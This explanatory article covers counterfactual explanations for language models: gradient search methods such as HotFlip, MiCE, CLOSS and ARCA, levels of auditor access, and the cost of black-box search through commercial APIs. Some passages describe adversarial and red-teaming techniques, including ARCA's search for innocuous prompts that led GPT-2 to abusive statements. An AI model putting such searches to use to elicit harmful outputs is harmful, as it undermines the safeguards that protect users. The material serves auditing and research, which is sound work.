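# Gradient-based counterfactual explanations and the auditing of closed language models

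## What a counterfactual explanation is, and what an auditor can see

A counterfactual explanation accounts for a model's output by naming a small change to the input that would have produced a different output. In the usual example, an automated lender tells a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been higher. Auditors, who independently test a company's systems for faults, can similarly ask which part of a prompt led a language model to its reply. The most direct way to search for the answer uses gradients. Calculating them requires being able to run the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it computes. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private. Outsiders reach these closed models through a product or an API, an interface that lets programs send prompts and receive replies, so they have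 to look for counterfactuals by other means.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) asked such a question about ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote messages from imaginary patients and recorded the service's responses. One patient was a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts who mentioned pills. One version of the message included normal results from three routine blood tests, and the other left them out. The researchers sent each version 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, remarks from friends and obstacles to getting care. The service's banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses to the version without blood results and in none of the 16 to the version with them.

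An auditor would want the smallest change to the prompt that would have brought up the banner. The study comes close to finding it, but the researchers compared two versions they had written by hand and did not look for a smaller edit, so it remains unknown whether deleting one test result would have been enough. The finding also does not hold in every scenario. Across seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each with and without medical findings, the banner appeared for only four of the 14 versions, so in at least three scenarios deleting the findings made no difference.

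### The definition and three criteria

McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, state the search as a constrained problem:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x is the original input, f is the model, y′ is the different output the auditor has in mind, and d measures how far the edited input x′ is from x. The solution is the input nearest to x that yields y′. Their example uses a classifier, a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. It labels "I loved the movie" as positive, and changing "loved" to "hated" makes the label negative.

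A good counterfactual is valid, sparse and plausible. It is valid if the edit changes the model's output. "I liked the movie" is one word away from the original and reads naturally, but it explains nothing if the label stays positive. A counterfactual is sparse if the edit changes little. "Two hours that I will never get back" might well flip the label, but it keeps only the word "I" from the original, so it cannot show which of the other words mattered. A counterfactual is plausible if somebody might write it, which rules out "I mildew the movie" even if the classifier labels it negative.

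Sparsity makes an explanation easier to read and less likely to mislead. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, points out that an edit larger than necessary can include irrelevant changes, which the reader will mistake for causes. For example, two of the three blood tests may have had nothing to do with the missing banner.

The choice of d determines which counterfactual is nearest, so it can change the explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) brought the idea of counterfactual explanation to automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for the smallest changes that would have given each student an average prediction. With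 a plain squared distance, the search produced impossible grade averages such as 8.4 and −1.6, because grade averages span a narrow range and even a large change in them added little to the distance. With a distance that adjusted for each variable's spread and favoured changing few variables, the search left the grade averages alone and altered the exam scores. For the two Black students in the example, it also changed their race to white.

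That last result shows that the predictions depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual leaving race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because each counterfactual reveals only some of the dependencies.

### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

Security researchers solve nearly the same problem for a different purpose. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, such as a 3-D printed turtle that an image classifier labels as a rifle. Wachter and colleagues described the smallest such alteration as "a counterfactual by a different name". *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent.

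Researchers disagree about what, if anything, separates counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Browne and Swift (2020) argue in *Semantics and explanation* that the two are formally equivalent and differ in meaning, because a person can make sense of a change in income but not of a change in scattered pixel values. Freiesleben thinks there is also a formal difference, because an adversarial example must be misclassified and a counterfactual need not be. If a classifier of handwritten digits never made a mistake, it would have no adversarial examples. It would still have counterfactuals, since one could ask what would turn a particular 3 into a 9 and get a sensible answer.

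The same pair of ChatGPT Health prompts illustrates both sides of Freiesleben's distinction, depending on which prompt is the starting point. If the patient should see the crisis banner in both versions, deleting the blood results from the longer message is a counterfactual that restores the right behaviour, while adding them to the shorter message is an adversarial example.

But an edit can be uninformative even when the classifier hasn't misclassified it. "I mildew the movie" has no correct label, so strictly speaking no classifier can misclassify it, but it is still useless as a reason. As Browne and Swift argue, an auditor who wants an explanation needs an edit that means something to a reader, and the plausibility criterion is meant to ensure this. Implausible edits are also a practical risk. McAleese and Keane note that methods borrowed from adversarial research generally do not aim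 for natural wording and tend to score poorly on plausibility.

### When the output is text

A sentiment classifier has two possible outputs, so the condition f(x′) = y′ is unambiguous. A chatbot writes a whole reply, and almost any edit to the prompt will change some word of it, so the auditor first has to define a score for how different two replies are.

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, do this by passing each reply to a second model that checks it for one trait, such as toxicity or political leaning. They treat the language model and the checker together as f, which brings the problem back to something like the original form. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, instead compare the new reply with the old one. If M(x) is the model's reply to prompt x, they look for the smallest edit such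 that

g(x, M(x), M(x′)) ≥ δ

where g is a score that the user chooses and δ is a threshold. One of their scores measures how strongly the new reply contradicts the old one, and another measures which of the two is more helpful. In one example, a prompt asked Meta's Llama 3.1 8B about the worst part of its job. Replacing "worst" with "most important" produced an informative answer that contradicted the first.

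Because the auditor picks the score, two auditors can reach different explanations of the same reply. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) show how much this choice can matter in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They followed up the ChatGPT Health study by testing general-purpose models, but not ChatGPT Health itself. Given a description of an asthma emergency, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 runs when allowed to answer in prose, but picked the emergency option in none of 25 runs when told to answer with a letter from A to D. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

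The models did not always do better when they answered in prose. On the original study's four emergency descriptions, six models fell short of recommending emergency care in 50% of prose answers, against 17% with the original answer form. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which requires sorting each paragraph of advice into one of four categories. The two language models that did the sorting in this part of the study disagreed on 11.5% of the prose answers. An auditor searching for the edit that makes a model "recommend emergency care" could therefore find one that is an artefact of the answer form. The crisis banner is a much easier target because the auditor only has to check whether it is on the screen.

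The same prompt can also produce different replies from one run to the next, so, as Goethals and colleagues observe, running it again unedited might produce the change the auditor was looking for. A valid edit therefore has to make the unwanted output less likely. A split of 0 out of 16 against 16 out of 16 is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the researchers ran each variant only once.

The auditor also has to decide what counts as an edit. Goethals and colleagues mostly replace single words with a row of underscores, but they also work with whole sentences. An auditor could instead delete a phrase or substitute a synonym. Each choice lets the auditor test something different, because deleting a normal blood result, for example, is a different intervention from replacing it with an abnormal one.

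### Inside a language model

How an auditor can search depends on which of the model's internal numbers the auditor can see. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers, and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. The weights are the numbers that determine this arithmetic, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Wachter and colleagues' law-school network had 941 weights, while large language models have billions. The activations are the intermediate results for a particular prompt.

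At the end of the calculation, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The system usually draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, which is one reason replies vary.

A gradient describes how a score would respond to small changes in the input. If the score is the probability that the next token is the letter D, the gradient gives the direction and rate at which that probability would change for every number in the input embeddings at once. Calculating it means working backwards through the model's layers, which requires access to the weights and activations. Someone searching for a counterfactual can use the gradient as a guide to which tokens are worth changing. Without it, they have to try edits and see what happens.

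### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the terms that most later literature uses. It calls contextual information "outside-the-box access".

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send prompts and see replies | Standard tests, hand-written edits, automated searches that rely on replies alone |
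| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal information, often token probabilities | Searches guided by changes in probability |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune (train the model further) | Gradient search, study of the model's internal workings, tests for dormant abilities |
| Contextual information | Facts about training and deployment, such as data, documentation and internal test results | Better-aimed tests and scrutiny of the developer's methods |

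Grey-box access lets an auditor detect partial progress much faster than black-box access does. Suppose an edit raises the probability of the letter D from 2% to 30%. The model will still usually reply with another letter, so an auditor who sees only replies would need many runs to notice the improvement. An auditor who sees token probabilities can see it at once and keep editing in the same direction.

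The first three levels are cumulative, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes, and contextual information is separate from them. An auditor might have a company's internal test reports but be able to test the model only through a chat window.

Grey-box access covers a wide range, and authors define it differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, include fine-tuning on the auditor's own data, which Casper and colleagues place at a higher level of access. Casper and colleagues also describe a form of grey-box access close to white-box, which they call "de facto white-box" access, where the auditor can run any computation on the model, including gradients, but cannot copy the weights. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, use a finer scale for language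 models. It starts with the reply text, adds word probabilities and then gives access to the model's layers one by one from the output inward, but has no step for gradients.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" differently from the table. Its grey-box investigator is typically a business that deploys another company's model and has its own logs and system prompts (standing instructions to the model) but cannot see the model's internals. In the table, this counts as black-box access plus contextual information.

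Ramaswamy and colleagues had restricted black-box access through the ordinary web interface, where they could not adjust the settings that control randomness. They describe the crisis banner as a feature of the platform, so a separate filter may have triggered it. An auditor with black-box access cannot examine such a filter separately from the language model, so the result applies to the product as a whole.

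### Who has to open the black box

Wachter and colleagues put "without Opening the Black Box" in their title, and the phrase is accurate for the person who receives the explanation. A loan applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 a year would have been enough, where £30,000 was not, can understand the decision, contest it or work towards a better one without knowing the model's weights. But the same paper attributes the efficiency of the search to modern models being differentiable, meaning that one can compute their gradients. Whoever runs that search to produce the explanation needs access to the model's internals.

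The paradox disappears if one party searches for the counterfactual and another receives it, and the 2017 proposal largely assumes this. The company could compute counterfactuals automatically with each decision. It could also offer what Wachter and colleagues call "auditing APIs", through which individuals or outside auditors would request counterfactuals and perhaps compute them directly. It would need to keep old versions of its model, since an explanation has to come from the version that made the decision. Wachter and colleagues think that providing counterfactuals would reveal less about trade secrets than disclosing the system's logic, if there are reasonable limits on how many the company has to provide.

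An auditor with black-box access can check part of what such a company reports. The auditor can test whether a proposed counterfactual is valid by sending the edited prompt, several times if the replies vary. It is much harder for the auditor to establish whether a smaller edit exists, or whether the company left out a more embarrassing one, because that requires an independent search.

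## How gradient search finds a counterfactual in text

The search that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017 closely resembles the training of a neural network. In training, an optimiser holds the examples fixed and adjusts the weights until the predictions fit. Wachter and colleagues held the weights fixed and adjusted the input instead, minimising

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is the squared gap between the prediction and the target, and λ sets the weight of that gap relative to the size of the edit.

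Suppose a lender scores applicants by multiplying their income, in thousands of pounds, by 0.02, and approves loans at 0.9. An applicant who earns £30,000 scores 0.6. Let the distance be ((x′ − x)/10)². Gradient descent starts at the applicant's real income and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. At first only the missed target affects the step, so the income rises. As it rises, the distance term increasingly opposes further increases. With λ = 25, the two terms balance at £37,500, where the score is 0.75 and the lender would still refuse the loan.

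Wachter and colleagues therefore raise λ and solve again. With λ = 225, the search settles at £43,500 and a score of 0.87. As λ grows, the answer approaches £45,000. They stop once the prediction is close enough to the target. In their diabetes example, the target risk score was 0.5 and the counterfactuals reached 0.51.

Anyone could solve the loan example by hand, but the gradient becomes useful when a neural network has many inputs, because each step can adjust them all. The search can settle in a local minimum, a point where every small step makes the loss worse although a better answer lies further away. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. They suggest offering the others as alternative explanations. *GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2025) builds on their method for tabular data, adding terms that favour few changes and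 realistic values. When its result is poor, it adds random noise to the variables it has already changed and searches again.

In the law-school example, the data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4, which match neither category. To avoid this, Wachter and colleagues ran the search twice, with race fixed at 0 and then at 1, and kept the closer counterfactual.

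### Why text breaks the method

Every variable in text has the problem that race had. A language model looks up each token's embedding in a table, and gradient descent can move the embedding of "loved" a little in any direction. The new point will almost certainly match no entry in the table, because there is no token halfway between "loved" and "hated". Rounding to the nearest token may give "loved" again, or a token whose effect is quite different from the one the search was aiming for.

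Trying every value, as Wachter and colleagues did for race, is infeasible for text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts. Researchers instead use the gradient indirectly. They use it to score token swaps, to choose where to edit, or to optimise a continuous representation of the text, which they then convert back into tokens.

### Scoring token swaps

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to estimate what each possible swap would do. If L is a loss that is low when the model gives the desired output, then

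predicted change in L ≈ (e_new − e_old) · ∇L

Here e_old is the current token's embedding, e_new is the replacement's, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss at e_old. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The formula is a first-order approximation, so it assumes that the slope of the loss stays the same all the way from e_old to e_new.

In a simplified example, each embedding has only two numbers. The current token is at (1, 0) and the gradient there is (0.5, −1), so the loss falls when the first number goes down or the second goes up. Moving to a candidate at (0, 1) changes the embedding by (−1, 1), and the predicted change in loss is −1 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = −1.5. Moving to a second candidate at (2, 0.5) changes the embedding by (1, 0.5), and the predicted change is 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. The first candidate ranks higher because its predicted loss is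 lower.

The formula only estimates the new loss, so the search then puts the top-scoring token into the text and runs the model forwards to measure it. If the loss was 2.0 and the formula predicts 0.5, the forward pass might give 1.4, or even 2.3. A search usually checks several high-scoring candidates this way and keeps the one that gives the lowest loss.

Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote the same calculation in terms of one-hot vectors, lists of zeros with a single 1 marking the chosen token. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains that looking up a row of the embedding table has no gradient, but multiplying a one-hot vector by the table gives the same embedding and has a gradient. A single backward pass therefore gives a score for every token in the vocabulary at every position. For a message of 60 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is three million possible swaps.

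One swap is often not enough to change the model's prediction, so HotFlip builds longer edits with a beam search, which keeps several partly edited texts at each step and extends the most promising. It recomputes the gradient after each swap because changing one word can alter the effect of changing another.

Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip to produce adversarial examples, so they increased the loss on the correct label. They mainly changed single characters. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about Soweto's centenary moved a classifier from 57% confidence in "World" to 95% in "Sci/Tech", which shows that the classifier is fragile but gives no intelligible reason for the original label.

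For whole words, they allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech, because swapping "good" for "bad" changes what a film review means. With those restrictions, they could fool the classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had labelled correctly. Someone looking for an explanation can drop the restrictions, since changing "good" to "bad" helps explain a positive label. Even the restricted edits can be informative. One changed the classifier's label by replacing "good" with "terrific" in a sentence that praised only the film's title. The classifier may have been counting words of praise regardless of what they described.

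### Choosing where to edit

The swap score doesn't measure whether the new sentence reads naturally. Another method uses the gradient to choose which words to change and a language model to write the replacements. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) does this in two stages.

They first trained an editor, a version of Google's T5 language model, to fill in blanks. For each training text, they computed the gradient of the label's score with respect to every token's embedding and added up the absolute values for each token. A large total means the score is sensitive to that token. They blanked out the tokens with the largest totals and trained the editor to restore them, given the rest of the text and the label.

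To explain a prediction, they blank out the sensitive tokens again but give the editor the opposite label. The editor proposes 15 ways of filling the gaps, and the classifier under study scores each one. If an edit flips the label, the search tries again with fewer blanks, and otherwise with more. It keeps the three best edits and can repeat the process for up to three rounds.

Ross and colleagues compared using the gradient to choose the blanks with choosing them at random. On film reviews, using the gradient reduced the average edit from 26% of the words to 17%. On a reading-comprehension test, it raised the share of edits that produced the intended answer from 80% to 92%. Most of the computation goes into trying candidates. A later round of the search takes 180 forward passes through the classifier and only three backward passes.

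One of the edits suggested that the classifier relied too heavily on the score at the end of a review. Changing the rating in a warm review from 7/10 to 4/10 was enough to make the label negative, though every sentence still praised the film. Ross and colleagues then found support for this in 902 edits that had each changed no more than 5% of a review. Edits towards a negative label removed high ratings and inserted low ones unusually often, and edits towards a positive label did the reverse.

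An auditor of a generative model has to choose an alternative output before looking for words to edit. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) took the gradient of the difference between two tokens' scores. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicted "barking". An ordinary gradient method tends to highlight "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but little else. Contrasting "barking" with "crying" highlights "dog", and contrasting it with "walking" highlights "stop". This shows an auditor where an edit is likely to work, but the auditor still has to find a replacement and test it.

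### Optimising a continuous stand-in

Gradient descent can also move the embeddings freely, with words chosen afterwards. Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, combine this with a language model in a method called CLOSS. They minimise a loss of the same form as the 2017 one, with one term for missing the desired label and another for the total distance the embeddings move. This distance is a sum of absolute differences, which encourages most embeddings to stay where they are.

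The optimised embeddings do not correspond to words, so CLOSS passes them through the classifier's layers and then through a language-model head, a final layer that converts activations into scores for every token. Pope and Fern retrain this head once beforehand, since the classifier's activations have drifted from those of the language model it was built on. CLOSS processes the embeddings from each of 30 steps along the optimisation path in this way, collecting a new suggestion for each position at each step. A gradient-based filter discards positions that matter little.

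The remaining suggested substitutions may work better together than alone. CLOSS estimates each one's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much a player adds to a team, by treating the substitutions as players. It tries many random combinations and compares the average effect of those with a given substitution to the average effect of those without it. A beam search then assembles the final edit, favouring substitutions with high values and edits that change fewer words. McAleese and Keane note that a simpler variant, which skips optimising the embeddings, fails more often but produces more natural text.

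Another stand-in replaces each token with a set of probabilities. A position might hold 60% "loved" and 40% "hated", and the model receives the corresponding blend of embeddings. Gradient descent can shift these percentages smoothly. Gumbel-softmax adds random noise and sharpens the blend so that it behaves more like a single token drawn at random. The search ends by keeping the most probable token at each position. Because the search optimised blends, the model may respond differently to the plain text.

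Learned masks apply the same idea to deletion. In *Explaining Fine-Tuned LLMs via Counterfactuals*, Wang, Chen and Kabir (2025) gave a fine-tuned language model a network of facts about bioinformatics tools and attached a number between 0 and 1 to each fact and each link. A value of 1 keeps the item and 0 removes it. They discouraged half-deleted items with a penalty that is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. However, the loss they give measures how much the network's text changes and does not include the model's reply. A mask is therefore only a candidate counterfactual until someone runs the model on the reduced network and gets a different answer.

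### Auditing what a model writes

The methods so far mostly start from a particular input and look for a change that would alter its label, but an auditor of a generative model may not yet have an example of the problem. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, search for one with an algorithm called ARCA. The auditor writes a score φ(x, o) that is high when prompt x and output o together show the target behaviour, such as a French prompt with an English continuation. ARCA then searches for a high-scoring pair in which o is what the model produces from x when it chooses the most probable token at every step.

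That condition has no useful gradient, because the most probable token stays the same under small changes and then switches abruptly. Jones and colleagues replace it with the probability of the output, and maximise

φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

If the model gives the whole output a probability above one half, each token must also have a probability above one half, which makes it the model's top choice. In practice, every token is often the top choice even when the output's probability is much lower.

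ARCA starts from random tokens and changes one at a time, in the prompt or in the output. It ranks every possible replacement with a first-order estimate, computes the exact score for the best few and keeps the best one. The gradient at an output token reflects how the token affects the text that follows, but not how likely the model was to write it, so for the last token of the output, the gradient of the probability term is zero. ARCA therefore reads the probability of each candidate token from a forward pass and uses the gradient only for the rest of the score.

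Searching for the prompt and output together lets an auditor describe a type of failure without knowing the exact words. Jones and colleagues found innocuous prompts that led GPT-2 to make abusive statements about celebrities, while an older method, AutoPrompt, found none that met their criteria. They also fixed the output, for example to the name of a US senator, and searched for prompts that produced it. "Florida governor" led GPT-2 to "Rick Scott", who had left that office, and "Russia USPS chairman" led to "Ed Markey", who has never held any such post.

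The search often fails. When Jones and colleagues targeted specific toxic phrases of three tokens, every method failed more often than it succeeded. Some phrases may be impossible to elicit with any prompt, so they also calculated success rates for only the phrases that at least one run had produced. On that measure, ARCA succeeded in 58% of runs on GPT-2, AutoPrompt in 29% and a Gumbel-softmax method in 4%.

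ARCA finds an example of a failure, but this is not yet a counterfactual explanation because there is no original prompt for it to stay close to. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) includes tasks that come closer. The goal is to make a different next word more likely by editing one sentence of a short story. In a story about a mountain hike, the model predicted that Max would reach the summit "triumphant". A gradient-based search rewrote the sentence about his preparations so that he had chosen unsuitable gear, which made "injured" more likely. The edit is readable and shows that the description of his preparations affected the prediction.

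### Editing activations instead of text

Sometimes an auditor already knows which edit changes the output and wants to know how it does so. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave two small reasoning models descriptions of moral disputes and asked whether the author of each description was in the wrong. Adding a remark that the user thought the author was in the wrong reduced the accuracy of DeepSeek's model from 72% to 63%, and of Google's Gemma 4 from 76% to 73%. Deleting the remark is the textual counterfactual. The models seldom mentioned the remark in their written reasoning. A keyword search of 500 responses from each model found explicit acknowledgement in 113 of DeepSeek's and four of Gemma's, though it may have missed some.

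To trace the remark's influence, the researchers took a finished response and computed the probability of each next token twice, once with the remark in the prompt and once without. Because the response was fixed, any difference came from the prompt and not from random variation in the wording. They then trained a small network to alter the activations around the middle of the model so that, given one prompt, the model would produce the other prompt's probabilities. For DeepSeek's model, these alterations closed 48% of the gap. When the network was trained to copy the other prompt's activations instead, it closed only 20%.

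The alterations that mattered most were often at spaces, line breaks and punctuation marks, or in the closing question. To check whether the small network had invented a route that the model does not normally use, Im and colleagues copied the model's own activations at those places from one run into the other. This closed 16% of the gap for Gemma and 19% for DeepSeek, about two to eight times as much as copying activations at the same number of random places. Editing the text could not have revealed this, because deleting a line break is different from removing the information that the model carries there. But more than four-fifths of the effect has not been located, and the study covers only one kind of remark.

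Activation edits can also replace text edits that nobody could write. Changing the gender of the person in a biography while keeping everything else equal might mean rewriting details throughout. In *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024) instead edit the text's internal representation. They isolate the part from which a linear formula could predict the attribute, replace it with the value that would be typical if the attribute were different, and leave the rest unchanged. The calculation needs no gradients, but it assumes that the attribute is encoded linearly, and it produces a list of numbers whose plausibility nobody can judge by reading them.

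### What each method needs from the model

| Method | What it takes from the target model |
|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | Predictions, and gradients with respect to the input |
| HotFlip | Predictions, and gradients with respect to the one-hot tokens |
| MiCE | Label probabilities for each candidate, and gradients with respect to the embeddings |
| CLOSS | Label scores, embeddings, gradients with respect to the embeddings, and activations from which to generate words |
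| Gumbel-softmax search | Output probabilities, the embedding table, gradients, and the ability to submit blended embeddings |
| ARCA | Probabilities for every possible next token, the embedding table, and gradients with respect to the embeddings |
| Lemberger and Saillenfest | The text's internal representation, and the classifier's prediction for an altered one |
| Im and colleagues | Next-token probabilities, activations at a chosen layer, the ability to overwrite them, and gradients through the later layers |

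None of these methods changes the target model's weights, though MiCE and CLOSS train extra components.

### Limits that remain with full access

The first-order score can be badly wrong. In the two-dimensional example, a third candidate at (0, 10) would get a predicted change of −10.5. If the loss started at 2.0, the formula would predict a loss of −8.5, but the losses that classifiers normally use cannot fall below zero. The slope at the current token predicts the loss poorly at such a distance. Embeddings of different words are often far apart, so this problem is common in text.

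The gradient estimate is most accurate for tokens close to the current one. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that make language models malfunction, therefore considers only those replacements, though this could exclude the word that would explain the output. ARCA instead averages the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens, which gives a rougher estimate over a wider area but loses detail around the current token. With either method, only a forward pass establishes whether a swap works.

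Even a swap that works may produce nonsense. In another story that Graham and colleagues used, economists assess a politician's healthcare plan, and the goal was to make the model predict that they would find it "rash" rather than "sound". The search replaced a sentence about the politician's research with "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." The edit succeeded by invoking the medical meaning of "rash". It is valid and reveals something about the model, but it doesn't explain how the model treats politicians who do their research.

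Adding a penalty for unlikely text helps, but it weakens the effect on the output. Likelihood is usually measured by the probability a language model assigns to each word. Graham and colleagues found that this measure agreed closely with human ratings, but text that repeats one word can also score well, so they discard results at both extremes. The search can exploit the auditor's own score in a similar way. When Jones and colleagues used a neural network to score toxicity, ARCA found text that the network wrongly rated as toxic, so they switched to a cruder word-by-word score.

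The search can also get stuck. Changing "New York" to "Los Angeles" takes two swaps, and "Los York" may be worse than either, so a method that accepts only improvements may never get there. Graham and colleagues address this by periodically asking a language model to rewrite the candidates, which can change several words at once. Cardoso and colleagues searched for text that activates particular internal features of Google's Gemma 2 2B, a related task that they describe as "highly prone to local minima". The starting text strongly affected whether a search succeeded, and searches run in parallel often ended with very different results. They therefore begin with several separate groups of candidates and stop any one group from crowding out the others.

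Full access to a model does not guarantee that a gradient search will find the smallest edit. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that part of a MiCE edit might have been enough to change the label. They compared MiCE's edits with human edits of the same 76 film reviews and found them similar in size, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people changed. One output can have several good counterfactuals, and a search returns the first one it reaches. A failed search also does not show that no counterfactual exists. Jones and colleagues say that their method does not solve the problem of certifying that a failure is absent.

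## Why the search stops at an API, and attempts to replace the gradient

Take a toy model in which a token's embedding is a single number, e. One layer multiplies e by 3 to give h, and the next squares h and halves the result, so the score is

s = 0.5h², where h = 3e

If the embedding e is 2, then h = 3e is 6 and the score, 0.5h², is 18. To get the gradient, we work backwards through the two layers and multiply their slopes. The slope of 0.5h² is h, which is 6, and the slope of 3e is 3, so the gradient is 18. Raising e by 0.01 should raise the score by about 0.18. The 3 is a weight and the 6 is an activation, and someone who sees only the score cannot work out either number. They cannot even tell which way to move e, because an embedding of −2 would also score 18 but have a gradient of −18.

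A language model has billions of weights and the toy model has only a handful, but the calculation has the same form for both. The table shows one step of a gradient search on a text prompt.

| Step | What the search uses | What an API user has |
|---|---|---|
| Convert the prompt into embeddings | The embedding table | The text only |
| Run the model forwards | The weights, and a record of the activations | Neither |
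| Compute the score | The exact probability of the output | A sampled reply, sometimes with token probabilities |
| Work backwards to the embeddings | The weights and the recorded activations | Neither |
| Score every possible swap | The gradient and the embedding table | Neither |
| Test the most promising swaps | More forward passes | The ability to send edited prompts and see sampled replies |

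An API user can test edited prompts but has no gradient to guide the choice of edits. Methods that optimise blended or continuous embeddings cannot even test their candidates, because the user cannot submit an embedding. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* lists text, images, audio and files as the possible inputs.

### What trying every swap would cost

Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens and the model's vocabulary has 100,000, about the size that *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives for GPT-4. There are about 20 million (200 × 100,000) ways to replace one token. With the first-order formula, one backward pass is enough to score all of these edits approximately. An API user has to send each edited prompt to the model, and if they send each one 30 times because replies vary, that takes about 600 million calls.

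OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices for the model of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and a limit of 15,000 requests a minute for the highest tier of customers. If each reply uses 300 output tokens, including hidden reasoning, a call costs 1.7 cents. The 600 million calls would cost about $10 million and take 28 days. OpenAI halves the price for work submitted in batches. Some models can return many replies to one request, but the user still pays for every output token, and output tokens account for $9 million of the bill.

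A well-funded auditor could conceivably pay that, but it would cover only single swaps, which are often not enough to change an output. There are 19,900 ways to choose two positions out of 200 and 10 billion ways to fill them, or about 200 trillion pairs of swaps. Running each pair 30 times would take six quadrillion calls, which at the same prices and speed would cost about $100 trillion and take about 750,000 years.

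Nobody searches this way, even with full access. An API user could instead keep the best single swap and then search for a second, which would take another 600 million calls. Like a gradient search, this can miss two swaps that work only together.

The cost falls much further if the possible replacements are narrowed beforehand. With 50 plausible replacements for each token, there are 10,000 single swaps, and running each one 30 times costs about $5,000 and takes 20 minutes. In practice, then, a gradient saves the auditor from drawing up a shortlist, and its substitutes are other ways to produce one.

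### What the providers' APIs return

Token probabilities are the most useful numbers that an ordinary API could give an auditor. Companies that provide them usually do so as "logprobs", the logarithms of the probabilities of the chosen token and a few of the most likely alternatives. By late 2026, OpenAI and Google had withdrawn them from many of their most capable models.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the settings that request logprobs unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have that option. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not have it either, so they presumably return no logprobs. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, and the instruction implies that they then return logprobs. But all three reason by default, so an auditor who turned reasoning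 off to get logprobs would be studying a configuration that most users never see.

The same rule applies to temperature, the setting that controls how random the replies are, so an auditor of a reasoning model cannot reduce the randomness and has to average over many replies. OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning of GPT-6 Astra either.

OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens but shows developers only a summary, and only on request. In a long conversation, the API can carry reasoning from earlier turns into later ones. From GPT-6.2 onwards, it drops that reasoning if someone edits a message that came before it. This could mislead an auditor who changes one word in an early message and replays the rest, because the edit also removes reasoning the model would have had when writing its next reply. The API reports when it has dropped reasoning, so the auditor can detect this and could make the comparison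 fair by removing the reasoning from both versions.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's API call Claude. The layer ignores requests for logprobs without giving an error message, so an auditor's program would keep running without the probabilities. It also returns only one reply per request. The page directs developers to Anthropic's own API for several other missing features, but not for logprobs. That API can return a summary of Claude's reasoning.

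Google introduced logprobs for Gemini on its cloud platform in July 2025, writing in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". In a later thread on Google's developer forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users reported that the feature had worked on preview versions of Gemini 3 and then stopped. When a developer called J_Kvt asked about this in another thread, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, the reply was that Gemini 3.X models intentionally no longer return logprobs. The reply gave no reason and did not mention later models.

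### How API outputs gave away part of a model

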